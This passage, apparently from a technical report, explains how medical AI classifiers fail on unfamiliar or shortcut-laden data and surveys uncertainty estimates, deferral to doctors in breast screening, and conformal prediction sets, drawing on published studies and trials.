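The best evidence that explanations help auditors comes from models built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined several in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Developers had often collected X-rays of infected and uninfected people from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. Some of the areas highlighted by the explanations were text markers near the edges of the images. The models seemed accurate on images from the original sources but did much worse on images from other hospitals.

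Testing on outside data would therefore have been enough to stop a hospital from relying on these models, even if nobody knew why they failed. Finding the cause mattered more to developers, who could then collect better data. But DeGrave and colleagues argued that outside testing is not enough in general, because a shortcut may work in the new hospital too.

Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, and a pneumonia model could plausibly do the same. Suppose hospitals everywhere tend to use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, and the pneumonia model has learned only to recognise a portable scanner. The numbers below are invented.

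| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 400 | 100 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 100 | 400 |
| Probability of pneumonia given by the model | 80% | 20% |

This model is 80% accurate and perfectly calibrated, and it would perform equally well at any other hospital with the same scanning habits. But it can't distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it if they were scanned on the same scanner. Its predictions mostly reflect what the staff already knew when they chose the scanner.

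Highlights might reveal the shortcut if portable scanners print a visible label on the image. If the model recognises the scanners by a faint difference in texture, the results for blurred backgrounds suggest that highlights would not reveal it. Testers could find the problem immediately, without any explanation, by comparing only patients on the same type of scanner. They could do this routinely where hospitals record the scanner type, but they would still miss any shortcut based on something nobody had thought to record.

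## A skin-disease classifier shown diseases it was not trained on

A classifier can also fail because a disease was missing from its training data. If it was trained on 26 skin diseases, it can only answer with one of those 26, so it will be wrong about a patient who has any other disease. The doctor mainly needs to know that the case is unlike the training data, and this should be one of the best uses for an uncertainty estimate.

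Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) built a detector for diseases missing from a classifier's training data, described in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* They used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants had taken up to six photos of each patient with ordinary digital cameras. Several dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. Twenty-six diseases had at least 100 cases each. The other 199 were rarer, some with a single case, but together they made up 22% of the cases, so a classifier trained only on the common diseases will often be shown others.

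The researchers split the rare diseases into 68 for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for the final test. The test included 937 cases of those 65 diseases, all new to the classifier, and 1,192 cases of the common ones. Guha Roy told Conroy (2022), in *Ask a Techspert*, that a classifier of cats and dogs can typically detect that a car is out of place, but that the differences between skin diseases are subtler than those between a truck and a pickup truck.

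### How the detector works

One way to use rare diseases in training is to add a single "none of these" answer to the 26 common ones. That answer then has to cover 68 very different diseases. Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each rare disease its own answer, which made 94 in all, and added up the probabilities of the rare ones:

p(unfamiliar | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over the 68 rare training diseases c

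Suppose the network gives a photo a 40% probability of eczema and a 5% probability of each of 12 rare diseases. Eczema is the most likely single answer, but the rare diseases add up to 60%. Although the patient may have none of the 12, that total suggests that the photo looks more like a rare disease than a common one.

Training minimises a sum of two penalties:

L = L_fine + 0.1 × L_coarse

L_fine is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct disease. L_coarse is small when the network gives a high total probability to the correct group, common or rare. L_coarse therefore rewards the network for placing probability on any of the rare diseases, which helps when the actual disease is not on the list. The weight on L_coarse has to be small. When the researchers raised it from 0.1 to 1, accuracy on the common diseases fell from 74% to about 51%, and detection also got worse.

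### How many it caught, and the false alarms

The final system averaged the scores of five networks and reached an AUC of 0.83, which means a random case of an unseen disease had an 83% chance of getting a higher score than a random case of a common one.

Guha Roy and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 61% at a true-positive rate of 95%, without specifying whether a "positive" is an unseen disease or a common one. It may not matter much. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 implies a rate of about 62% either way. The two readings then describe a cautious and a permissive cut-off for the same detector. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, 200 of them with unseen diseases, the results would be roughly:

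| Cut-off | Unseen diseases flagged (of 200) | Common diseases flagged by mistake (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 190 | 491 |
| Permissive | 77 | 40 |

With the cautious cut-off, the classifier would answer for fewer than a third of the patients. With the permissive one, 123 patients would get an answer that has to be wrong, with no warning. Results in a real clinic might be somewhat better, because some patients with rare diseases would have one of the 68 used in training.

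The detector did best on diseases that can kill or permanently impair people if untreated, with an AUC of 0.89, though the test included only 64 such cases. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) compares the system with a simpler ensemble by giving one penalty point for a wrong answer and half a point for withholding an answer on a common disease. The system had the lower penalty at every detection rate, and its penalty was lowest when it flagged 92% of unseen diseases. This scoring favours caution, since on the test set a program that never answered would get 596 penalty points, while the classifier would get about 1,220 if it always answered. A dermatologist checked the penalties, but the paper calls them simplifications.

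### Why ordinary confidence misses unfamiliar cases

The simplest detector flags a case when the highest probability the classifier gives any disease is low, so it needs no examples of rare diseases in training. In the dermatology test, it had an AUC of only 0.72.

A classifier computes a score z for each disease and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the photo shows, and they depend only on the differences between scores. A high probability therefore means that one disease on the list fits much better than the others, which can happen even when that disease fits the photo poorly.

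Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common kind of network the problem gets worse with distance. A ReLU network consists of units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The argument goes as follows:

1. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input.
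2. Someone who keeps moving away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a region that goes on forever.
3. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless the rates are identical, one score pulls ahead of the others without limit.
4. The probability of that class approaches 100%.

For example, suppose there are two classes and the first one's lead grows by half a point per unit of distance. At a distance of 2, the lead is 1 point and the confidence is 73%. The confidence rises to 99.3% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at 20. By contrast, Hein and colleagues show that an older design, the radial basis function network, assigns about equal confidence to every class far from the data.

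The theorem does not directly apply to photos, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a photo can only be so far from the training data. A photo of a rare rash is also fairly close to photos of common ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an explanation that fits the dermatology case better. A classifier learns only the differences that help it separate its own classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its internal representations of the two overlapped heavily. A detector that used those representations had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

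### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the fix that worked well for Guo and colleagues on familiar data, divides every score by a constant T:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Suppose again that there are two classes. A familiar case with a lead of 3 points gets 95% confidence, and an unfamiliar one with a lead of 6 gets 99.8%. Setting T = 2 lowers these to 82% and 95%, but the unfamiliar case still has the higher confidence, and no value of T can reverse the order. With more classes, rescaling can change the order somewhat, but Hein and colleagues point out that it cannot detect the very confident predictions described in their theorem.

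Temperature scaling can do harm when the data change. Ovadia and colleagues trained a model to predict clicks on advertisements, then replaced some of the categories in the data with random ones. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and error ranking, was worse with temperature scaling than with no correction.

### Ensembles and disagreement

The separately trained networks in an ensemble should agree where the training data determine the answer. Elsewhere they may differ, because each has filled the gap in its own way. A common measure of disagreement uses entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two:

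H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

| Probability of disease from three networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Researchers usually treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The first two rows have the same average prediction, so a single confidence score would be the same for both. The networks' predictions conflict in the first row, while in the second each network gives the possible diagnoses about equal probability. The third row could be a photo of an unseen disease. Because the networks all learned from the same 26 diseases, they may all make the same mistake.

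Ensembles therefore work better when their members differ. Guha Roy and colleagues measured how often pairs of networks gave different answers, but only to study the networks' diversity. They flagged cases using the networks' average unfamiliarity score. Networks of their best type had an average AUC of 0.79 individually, and five of them together reached 0.82. Those five all started from the same pretrained network, so only their final layers began with different values. The 0.83 came from a mixture of three networks pretrained on everyday photos and two pretrained on unlabelled photos of skin.

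Ovadia and colleagues found that single networks with twice as many filters did no better than smaller ones under medium or severe distortion, so the benefit does not come from size alone. They also trained models to sort messages from ten online discussion groups and tested them on messages from ten others. Only ensembles consistently gave more uncertain predictions for messages from the new groups.

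### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. Van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) took this up in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* because radiologists at their hospital had asked for an uncertainty estimate. The team had built a model that uses CT scans to sort tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, into low and high risk. They had data on only 132 patients, and the radiologists wanted to know how sure they could be about a new one.

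The model uses two features of the tumour, so every patient is a point on a flat graph. For a patient whom the model labels high-risk, the uncertainty score is

score = D_high × (D_high / D_low)

where D_high and D_low are the distances to the nearest high-risk and low-risk patients in the training data. Lower is better. A patient at a distance of 1 from both groups scores 1. A patient at a distance of 4 from the nearest high-risk case and 40 from the nearest low-risk one scores 0.4. The second patient is much less like anyone in the training data and gets the better score. van Daalen and colleagues illustrate this failure themselves and suggest that a better measure would take account of the empty space around a patient.

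Image classifiers need a different version, because distances between raw pixels mean little. A common method, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the numbers in one of the network's last layers, written here as a list z:

d(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

μ_c is the average list for disease c, and Σ records how much the numbers normally vary, alone and together. With a single number, this is the squared distance from the nearest average, measured in standard deviations. A gap of 3 counts as 9 if the standard deviation is 1, but only as 1 if it is 3.

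In the dermatology test this method had an AUC of 0.68, lower than plain confidence. Guha Roy and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data. Each list had 512 numbers, so by their count the method had to estimate over 262,000 quantities from about 8,900 training cases of common diseases. According to Li and colleagues, another difficulty is that most directions in the list are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar image and obscure the useful ones. Keeping only the useful directions raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best choice for one kind made the detector worse at spotting others.

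One advantage of distance over confidence is that software can display the nearest training cases. If none of them looks like the patient's rash, a dermatologist has a reason to distrust the answer even if the distance score is low. This display is both an explanation and an uncertainty estimate, and it resembles the examples of similar patients that the Toronto doctors found useful.

### What training with outliers adds

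The dermatology results allow a comparison of most of these methods on the same cases:

| Method | Rare diseases in training? | AUC | Accuracy on common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.68 | 69% |
| Plain confidence | No | 0.72 | 69% |
| Training for low confidence on rare diseases | Yes | 0.73 | 68% |
| One "none of these" answer | Yes | 0.76 | 73% |
| An answer for each rare disease, plus the group penalty | Yes | 0.79 | 74% |
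| Mixed ensemble of five such networks | Yes | 0.83 | 76% |

The method in the fifth row did better when more rare diseases were included in training. It scored 0.73 with 17 of them, hardly better than plain confidence, then 0.77 with 34 and 0.79 with all 68. The gains had not levelled off.

Li and colleagues show that this approach depends heavily on the choice of examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in this third category but did badly on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines. Google's detector had favourable conditions in this respect, because the rare diseases in training and in the test came from the same clinics and cameras. We can therefore infer little from its results about how it would handle a photo of a tattoo.

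Training a classifier to give low confidence can also make it worse at classification. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, such training reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images. Similarly, a skin-disease classifier trained to give low confidence on anything unusual may recognise eczema less often in photos from a clinic's new camera.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

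Li and colleagues think that better methods of the same type will not solve the problem. A confidence score shows whether the classifier is unsure which of its classes to choose, and a distance score shows whether its internal representation of the case is unusual. Neither measures whether the case comes from outside the training data, so either score can miss a case that does or flag one that doesn't.

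Classifiers can be unsure about familiar cases that are ambiguous, such as the many photos in ImageNet, a standard collection, that contain several objects. When the researchers used confidence to separate these photos from photos of unseen classes, the AUC was only about 0.6. This matters for the dermatology results because Guha Roy and colleagues had removed patients with more than one condition or more than one primary diagnosis. A clinic cannot turn such patients away, so it would probably see more false alarms than the test suggests.

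In other cases, a classifier is confident about an unfamiliar image. Classifiers trained on ImageNet assigned as much confidence to pictures of striped textures as to images from the classes they were trained on. Across 14 models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues tested a very large network pretrained on images from the internet. They trained a simple rule on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector would have. Even so, the rule's AUC on a hard test was more than 0.05 below a perfect score, because the network represented some familiar and unfamiliar images almost identically.

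### The dispute over epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues reject the idea that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would solve this, as many researchers had hoped. An ambiguous photo was supposed to have high aleatoric uncertainty and an unfamiliar one high epistemic uncertainty, so a detector could use only the second. In their thought experiment, an ensemble has unlimited training data on the familiar classes. Every network in it would arrive at the same parameters, and the disagreement used to measure epistemic uncertainty would vanish. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so disagreement cannot measure unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues also tested a method that keeps a range of plausible parameters for a network's last layer, and it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added familiar training data.

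The thought experiment is strongest for models that enough data can determine completely. A more flexible model could still allow many different answers where it has no data, however much it has elsewhere. The experiment covered only a linear layer with three classes, so it does not show how much the problem affects real ensembles.

Part of the dispute is about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Van Daalen and colleagues use the usual definition, uncertainty that more or better data would reduce, and measure it by distance from the training cases. Li and colleagues measure it by the range of plausible parameters. The usual definition is ambiguous because it does not specify which data would be added, and the two measures can respond differently to the same data. For example, ten thousand more photos of eczema would bring the networks closer to agreement, but they would not bring a patient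 with an unseen disease any closer to the training cases.

### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can be sure of learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone if the two can overlap. Suppose a rash is equally typical of a common disease that the classifier was trained on and a disease that it was not. The classifier should label the rash as the common disease if 20% of patients with the rash have the unseen one, but flag it if 80% do. The training data contain no cases of the unseen disease, so the classifier can't learn from them which policy is right.

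Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap. For the fully connected networks that Fang and colleagues studied, it is learnable in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photos meet this condition, but there are so many possible photos that the guarantee is unlikely to help in practice. Detection is more feasible when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for AUC and repeats the conclusion that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

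Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are somewhat more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They use a weaker standard, which sets no limit in advance on how many training examples a method may need. Under this standard, detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A simple method is to accept a new input only if it is within τ of a training example. This never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate. But if the gap can be arbitrarily small, detection is not learnable in general, even by the weaker standard.

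These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that methods may work in practice because real data are easier to handle. In the dermatology data, however, some of the unseen diseases got scores in the range where the common ones were most concentrated, so there was no clear gap between the two groups.

### What "robust" can promise, and who can check it

If no detector works for every unfamiliar input, developers who call one robust have to specify which inputs they tested and at what false-alarm rate. Google's system separated 65 unseen skin diseases from 26 common ones with an AUC of 0.83, in photos from the same sites as the training data. That result doesn't show how well the system would work on photos from another country's clinics or from patients' own phones. Ovadia and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates got worse as the data changed more, whatever the method.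 A method that did best on handwritten digits was also hard to get working on larger datasets, so success on one kind of data is not strong evidence of success on another.

A doctor cannot tell from the screen that the detector has missed a case, because a patient with a low score and a disease the classifier was not trained on gets a diagnosis and no flag, just like a patient with ordinary eczema. A sudden rise in flags might alert staff that something has changed, but there may be no rise if the detector has stopped working.

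A clinic can estimate how many unseen diseases the classifier fails to flag by checking a random sample of unflagged cases. Ovadia and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled cases from the new setting can compare a model's confidence with its accuracy there. In the invented clinic above, a random check of 100 unflagged patients would find about 14 unseen diseases with the permissive cut-off and about 3 with the cautious one. If the rate under the cautious cut-off doubled, staff would need to check around 300 patients to be reasonably sure of noticing. They would also need diagnoses from biopsies or from doctors who had not seen the classifier's answer, since an unflagged diagnosis of eczema could persuade a doctor that a rare rash is a common one.

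## Breast screening: using a score to decide which cases a doctor reads

A hospital can also use an uncertainty estimate without showing it to anyone. Software uses the score to decide whether a case goes to a doctor, so nobody has to work out what to do with a percentage. Breast screening is a natural place to try this because in many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), although the great majority of women screened have no cancer and many countries are short of radiologists.

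### Coverage and error

For a model that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of cases it answers, and the error at that coverage is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 380 of 1,000 cases and gets 19 of them wrong, its coverage is 38% and its error is 5%.

In the usual design, which Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) set out in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, the model answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off τ. Let g be 1 for a case it answers and 0 for one it declines, and let w be 1 if its answer would be wrong and 0 otherwise. Writing E for the average over all cases,

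coverage = E[g]

error at that coverage = E[w × g] / E[g]

Raising τ lowers the coverage, and it also lowers the error if the model ranks cases well by how likely it is to be wrong. A hospital can set the error it will accept and let the model answer as many cases as that limit allows, or set the number of cases its doctors can read and minimize the model's error on the rest.

Neither figure accounts for the doctor's chance of error. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will send the doctor some cases that the doctor is even more likely to get wrong. A good deferral rule has to compare the model's chance of error with the doctor's.

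### Learning where doctors do better

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built such a rule, called CoDoC, at Google and DeepMind and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). CoDoC is a small program that works on top of an existing diagnostic model without changing it. For each past case it learns from, it needs only the model's score, the doctor's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease.

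Suppose the model's score z is low enough that it would answer "no cancer". Sending women with that score to a doctor is worthwhile if

λ × P(z, doctor recalls | cancer) > (1 − λ) × P(z, doctor recalls | no cancer)

The probability on the left is the share of all women with cancer who both have this score and would be recalled by the doctor for more tests. The one on the right is the same share among all healthy women, for whom a recall is needless. The hospital chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much sensitivity (the share of cancers found) matters compared with specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). When the model would predict cancer, CoDoC instead compares the false alarms a doctor would prevent with the cancers a doctor would miss.

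In this invented example, the past cases include 400 women with cancer and 20,000 without, and λ is ½:

| Model's score | Model's answer | Effect of using a doctor instead | Sensitivity | Specificity | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | No cancer | 1 more cancer found, 300 more false alarms | +0.25 points | −1.5 points | Model |
| Just below the cut-off | No cancer | 12 more cancers found, 200 more false alarms | +3 points | −1 point | Doctor |
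| Very high | Cancer | 8 more cancers missed, 40 fewer false alarms | −2 points | +0.2 points | Model |

CoDoC can use an uncalibrated score because it learns from the outcomes how reliable each score is. The score must still contain some information about which cases the doctor reads better than the model.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system that also answered when it was certain and referred the other mammograms to a radiologist. It used the cut-offs that worked best on past cases. When those cases include few cancers, many cut-offs can look equally good, so CoDoC smooths the counts into curves before choosing its cut-offs. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost the same results with plenty of past cases, and that CoDoC did better with few.

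### Results on past mammograms

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Doctors confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred a case, the case went through the normal British procedure of two readers and, if necessary, a third opinion.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal procedure for everyone | 67.6% | 96.1% |
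| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. False alarms fell from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%, a reduction of about a fifth, though the paper's abstract gives 25%.

CoDoC also helped with a model that was much worse than radiologists. On mammograms from New York, a different developer's model had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%, compared with 96.7% and 84.5% for a single radiologist. Using CoDoC to combine the two kept the radiologist's sensitivity, raised specificity to 90.9%, and needed fewer than half as many readings. The test included only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figures are rough.

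The researchers tried CoDoC with five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and it improved only three. To see whether a more complex rule could improve the other two, they allowed deferral in up to ten separate score bands and gave the rule the unfair advantage of learning from the test cases. Even then, the two products barely improved. Radiologists may still have been right about some X-rays that those products got wrong, but the researchers could not identify those X-rays from the score.

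All these results come from simulations that use opinions doctors had already given. They assume that a doctor reads a deferred case just as they would have without the system, an assumption that did not hold for the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

### A trial that used a risk score

The best evidence from real screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a commercial system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. An interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, gives the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in that group:

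| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

A risk score measures how likely a woman is to have cancer, whereas an uncertainty estimate measures how likely the system is to be wrong about her. An obvious tumour should get a very high risk score with little uncertainty. An image too poor to interpret might get a low risk score with little evidence to support it. Under the rule in MASAI, two radiologists would read the image with the obvious tumour, but only one would read the poor image.

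A calibrated probability of cancer can serve as an uncertainty estimate, because if the probability is 7%, the answer "no cancer" is wrong 7% of the time. The scores in MASAI only rank examinations, and the manufacturer set them so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. But high risk and high uncertainty still overlap in screening, because cancer is rare. Even at a score of 10, only one woman in 14 had a cancer that the radiologists found, and "no cancer" was most likely to be wrong for the women with this score.

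Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The false-alarm rate was about the same.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are missed by screening and found before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening did not increase interval cancers by more than the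 20% its designers had allowed, but it did not show that AI reduces them. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the rule about readers. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas of the image. These marks may account for many of the extra cancers found. But the workload fell mostly because one radiologist instead of two read the images for 92% of the women.

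RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in which a model produced a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its uncertainty, based on entropy. When the model was certain, it decided whether to recall the woman. Two radiologists read the other cases. On past examinations, the model would have decided 38% of cases alone, with almost no change in recalls or in cancers found. Its AUC was 0.96 on the cases it was certain about and 0.87 on the others, so the uncertainty estimate separated easier cases from harder ones.

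*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal to reduce reading further by having radiologists read only the scans with a high risk score. On past scans, this would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. England began a trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

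### Who is left with the errors

The Dutch model was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so more of them would still have had two radiologists read their mammograms. CoDoC, which had no access to patients' ages, likewise deferred to a doctor more often for women over 70, for whom the model did worse than the human reader.

Letting a model abstain does not always improve accuracy for every group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested models that could abstain, using five collections of images and text. Average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and some groups got less accurate answers than they had without abstention. In one collection, of chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs often appeared alongside support devices such as tubes. A model that uses the device as a shortcut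 can be wrong with high confidence about patients who have fluid but no device.

These invented numbers show how the average can hide the harm:

| | Most patients (900) | Fluid but no device (100) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model answers every case | 90% | 45% | 85.5% |
| Cases answered with a confidence cut-off | 700 | 40 | 740 |
| Accuracy on those cases | 97% | 35% | 93.6% |

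In the smaller group, the model's confidence is lower for correct answers than for errors, so the cut-off removes more correct answers than errors. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a family of confidence distributions that includes the bell curve, abstention raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. When they trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before abstention, abstention helped every group.

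CoDoC's comparison with doctors offers only partial protection, because it treats everyone with the same score alike. If the model's answer is better for most patients with a certain score, every patient with that score gets it, including any small group for whom the doctor would do better. A hospital can check for this by reporting coverage and error separately for each group, if it has recorded which patients belong to each one.

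### Prediction sets

A model that is unsure can also narrow down the possibilities and leave the choice to a doctor. A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. It works with any classifier:

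1. Set aside some cases with known answers that played no part in training, for example 99 patients.
2. For each of them, take the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. This is the error score. It is high when the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. Sort the error scores from smallest to largest. With n cases and an allowed error rate of α, the cut-off is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 99 cases and a 90% target, that is 0.9 × 100, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
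4. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of every possible diagnosis, and list each diagnosis for which the result is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list will include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the model gives a patient probabilities of 55% for eczema, 25% for psoriasis and 12% for ringworm, the list will contain only eczema and psoriasis. The list is usually longer when the prediction is less certain.

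The method comes with a guarantee. If Y is the right answer for a new patient and C is the list, then

P(Y is in C) ≥ 1 − α

If the new patient is like the other 99, their error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the right diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, although a bad model will produce long lists, as will a very small sample. With 9 cases and a 95% target, step 3 would need the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so every list has to include every diagnosis.

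The guarantee holds on average, not for each patient. If the list contains the right diagnosis for 95% of 800 patients with common conditions and for 70% of 200 patients with unusual ones, the overall rate is 90%. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe these lists as personalised measures of uncertainty. Developers can get a similar guarantee for each of several groups, but they need more data and have to choose the groups in advance.

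It also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. The same assumption failed for classifiers' confidence scores under distribution shift. If a patient's disease was missing from the training data, the list will never include it.

### What people do with a prediction set

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether such lists help people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which people used a model's suggestions to do tasks. Those who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who saw fixed-length lists with the same coverage guarantee. This is good evidence that varying the list's length with the model's uncertainty helps, but it does not show whether a list is better than one answer with a confidence score.

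Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues got more mixed results in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. On easy images, people shown prediction sets did no better, and sometimes worse, than people shown the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers. The sets were more useful on unfamiliar images, especially when they were short. Some participants chose a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to limit which labels they considered.

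Hullman also worked on that experiment, and the 2025 analysis explains why people might reasonably use the same list in different ways. A prediction set doesn't show which of its answers are more likely. With a calibrated probability, people can also consider how bad each mistake would be and work out the best action, as in the earlier example of reporting breast cancer whenever its probability is above about 1%.

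Suppose a doctor sees a list of two diagnoses, a harmless mole and melanoma, and assume for simplicity that one of them is correct. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as a needless referral, the doctor should refer the patient when the chance of melanoma is above 1/21, or about 5%.

| How the doctor reads the list | Chance of melanoma | Expected loss if reassured | Expected loss if referred | Action |
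|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an earlier belief that melanoma is rare | 2% | 0.4 | 0.98 | Reassure |
| Treats both entries as equally likely | 50% | 10 | 0.5 | Refer |
| Prepares for the worst | Not used | 20 at worst | 1 at worst | Refer |

The 90% guarantee is compatible with all three. Whether reassuring this patient would be a mistake depends on a probability that the list does not include. Experiments that count correct labels also miss this, because they treat every mistake as equally serious.

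The analysis also identifies a weakness in the general case for uncertainty estimates, because a calibrated model's probabilities can mislead someone who has information the model lacks, as in the earlier example of the doctor who disagreed with one. Hullman and colleagues say that arguments for uncertainty estimates as an aid to trust, including the one by Bhatt and colleagues, usually rely on the unstated assumption that the person has no such information. If that is true, people would often do best to let the model decide, but otherwise they need to know how their own information should change the probability.

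### The doctor who asks why a case was deferred

A radiologist who receives a deferred mammogram may want to know what was wrong with it. CoDoC cannot provide this. It uses only the score, so the reason for any deferral is that radiologists did better than the model on past images with similar scores. That is equally true of a blurred image, a dense breast and an unusual tumour, although the first calls for another X-ray and the second perhaps for an ultrasound. Dvijotham and colleagues had a radiologist write notes on some of the deferred images, which suggests that they too wanted to know more than the score could tell them. (A system that gives reasons for its uncertainty would meet this need, if the reasons were correct.)

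The objection is weaker here than when a model contradicts a doctor. The radiologist has no answer from the model to accept or reject, and reads the mammogram as radiologists did before AI. Knowing why the model was unsure might save time, but it could also draw attention to one part of the image and away from another. MASAI's designers deliberately showed radiologists the risk score to influence their attention. They expected radiologists to read high-risk images more carefully and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. False alarms did not increase, but the trial had no group in which the score was hidden.

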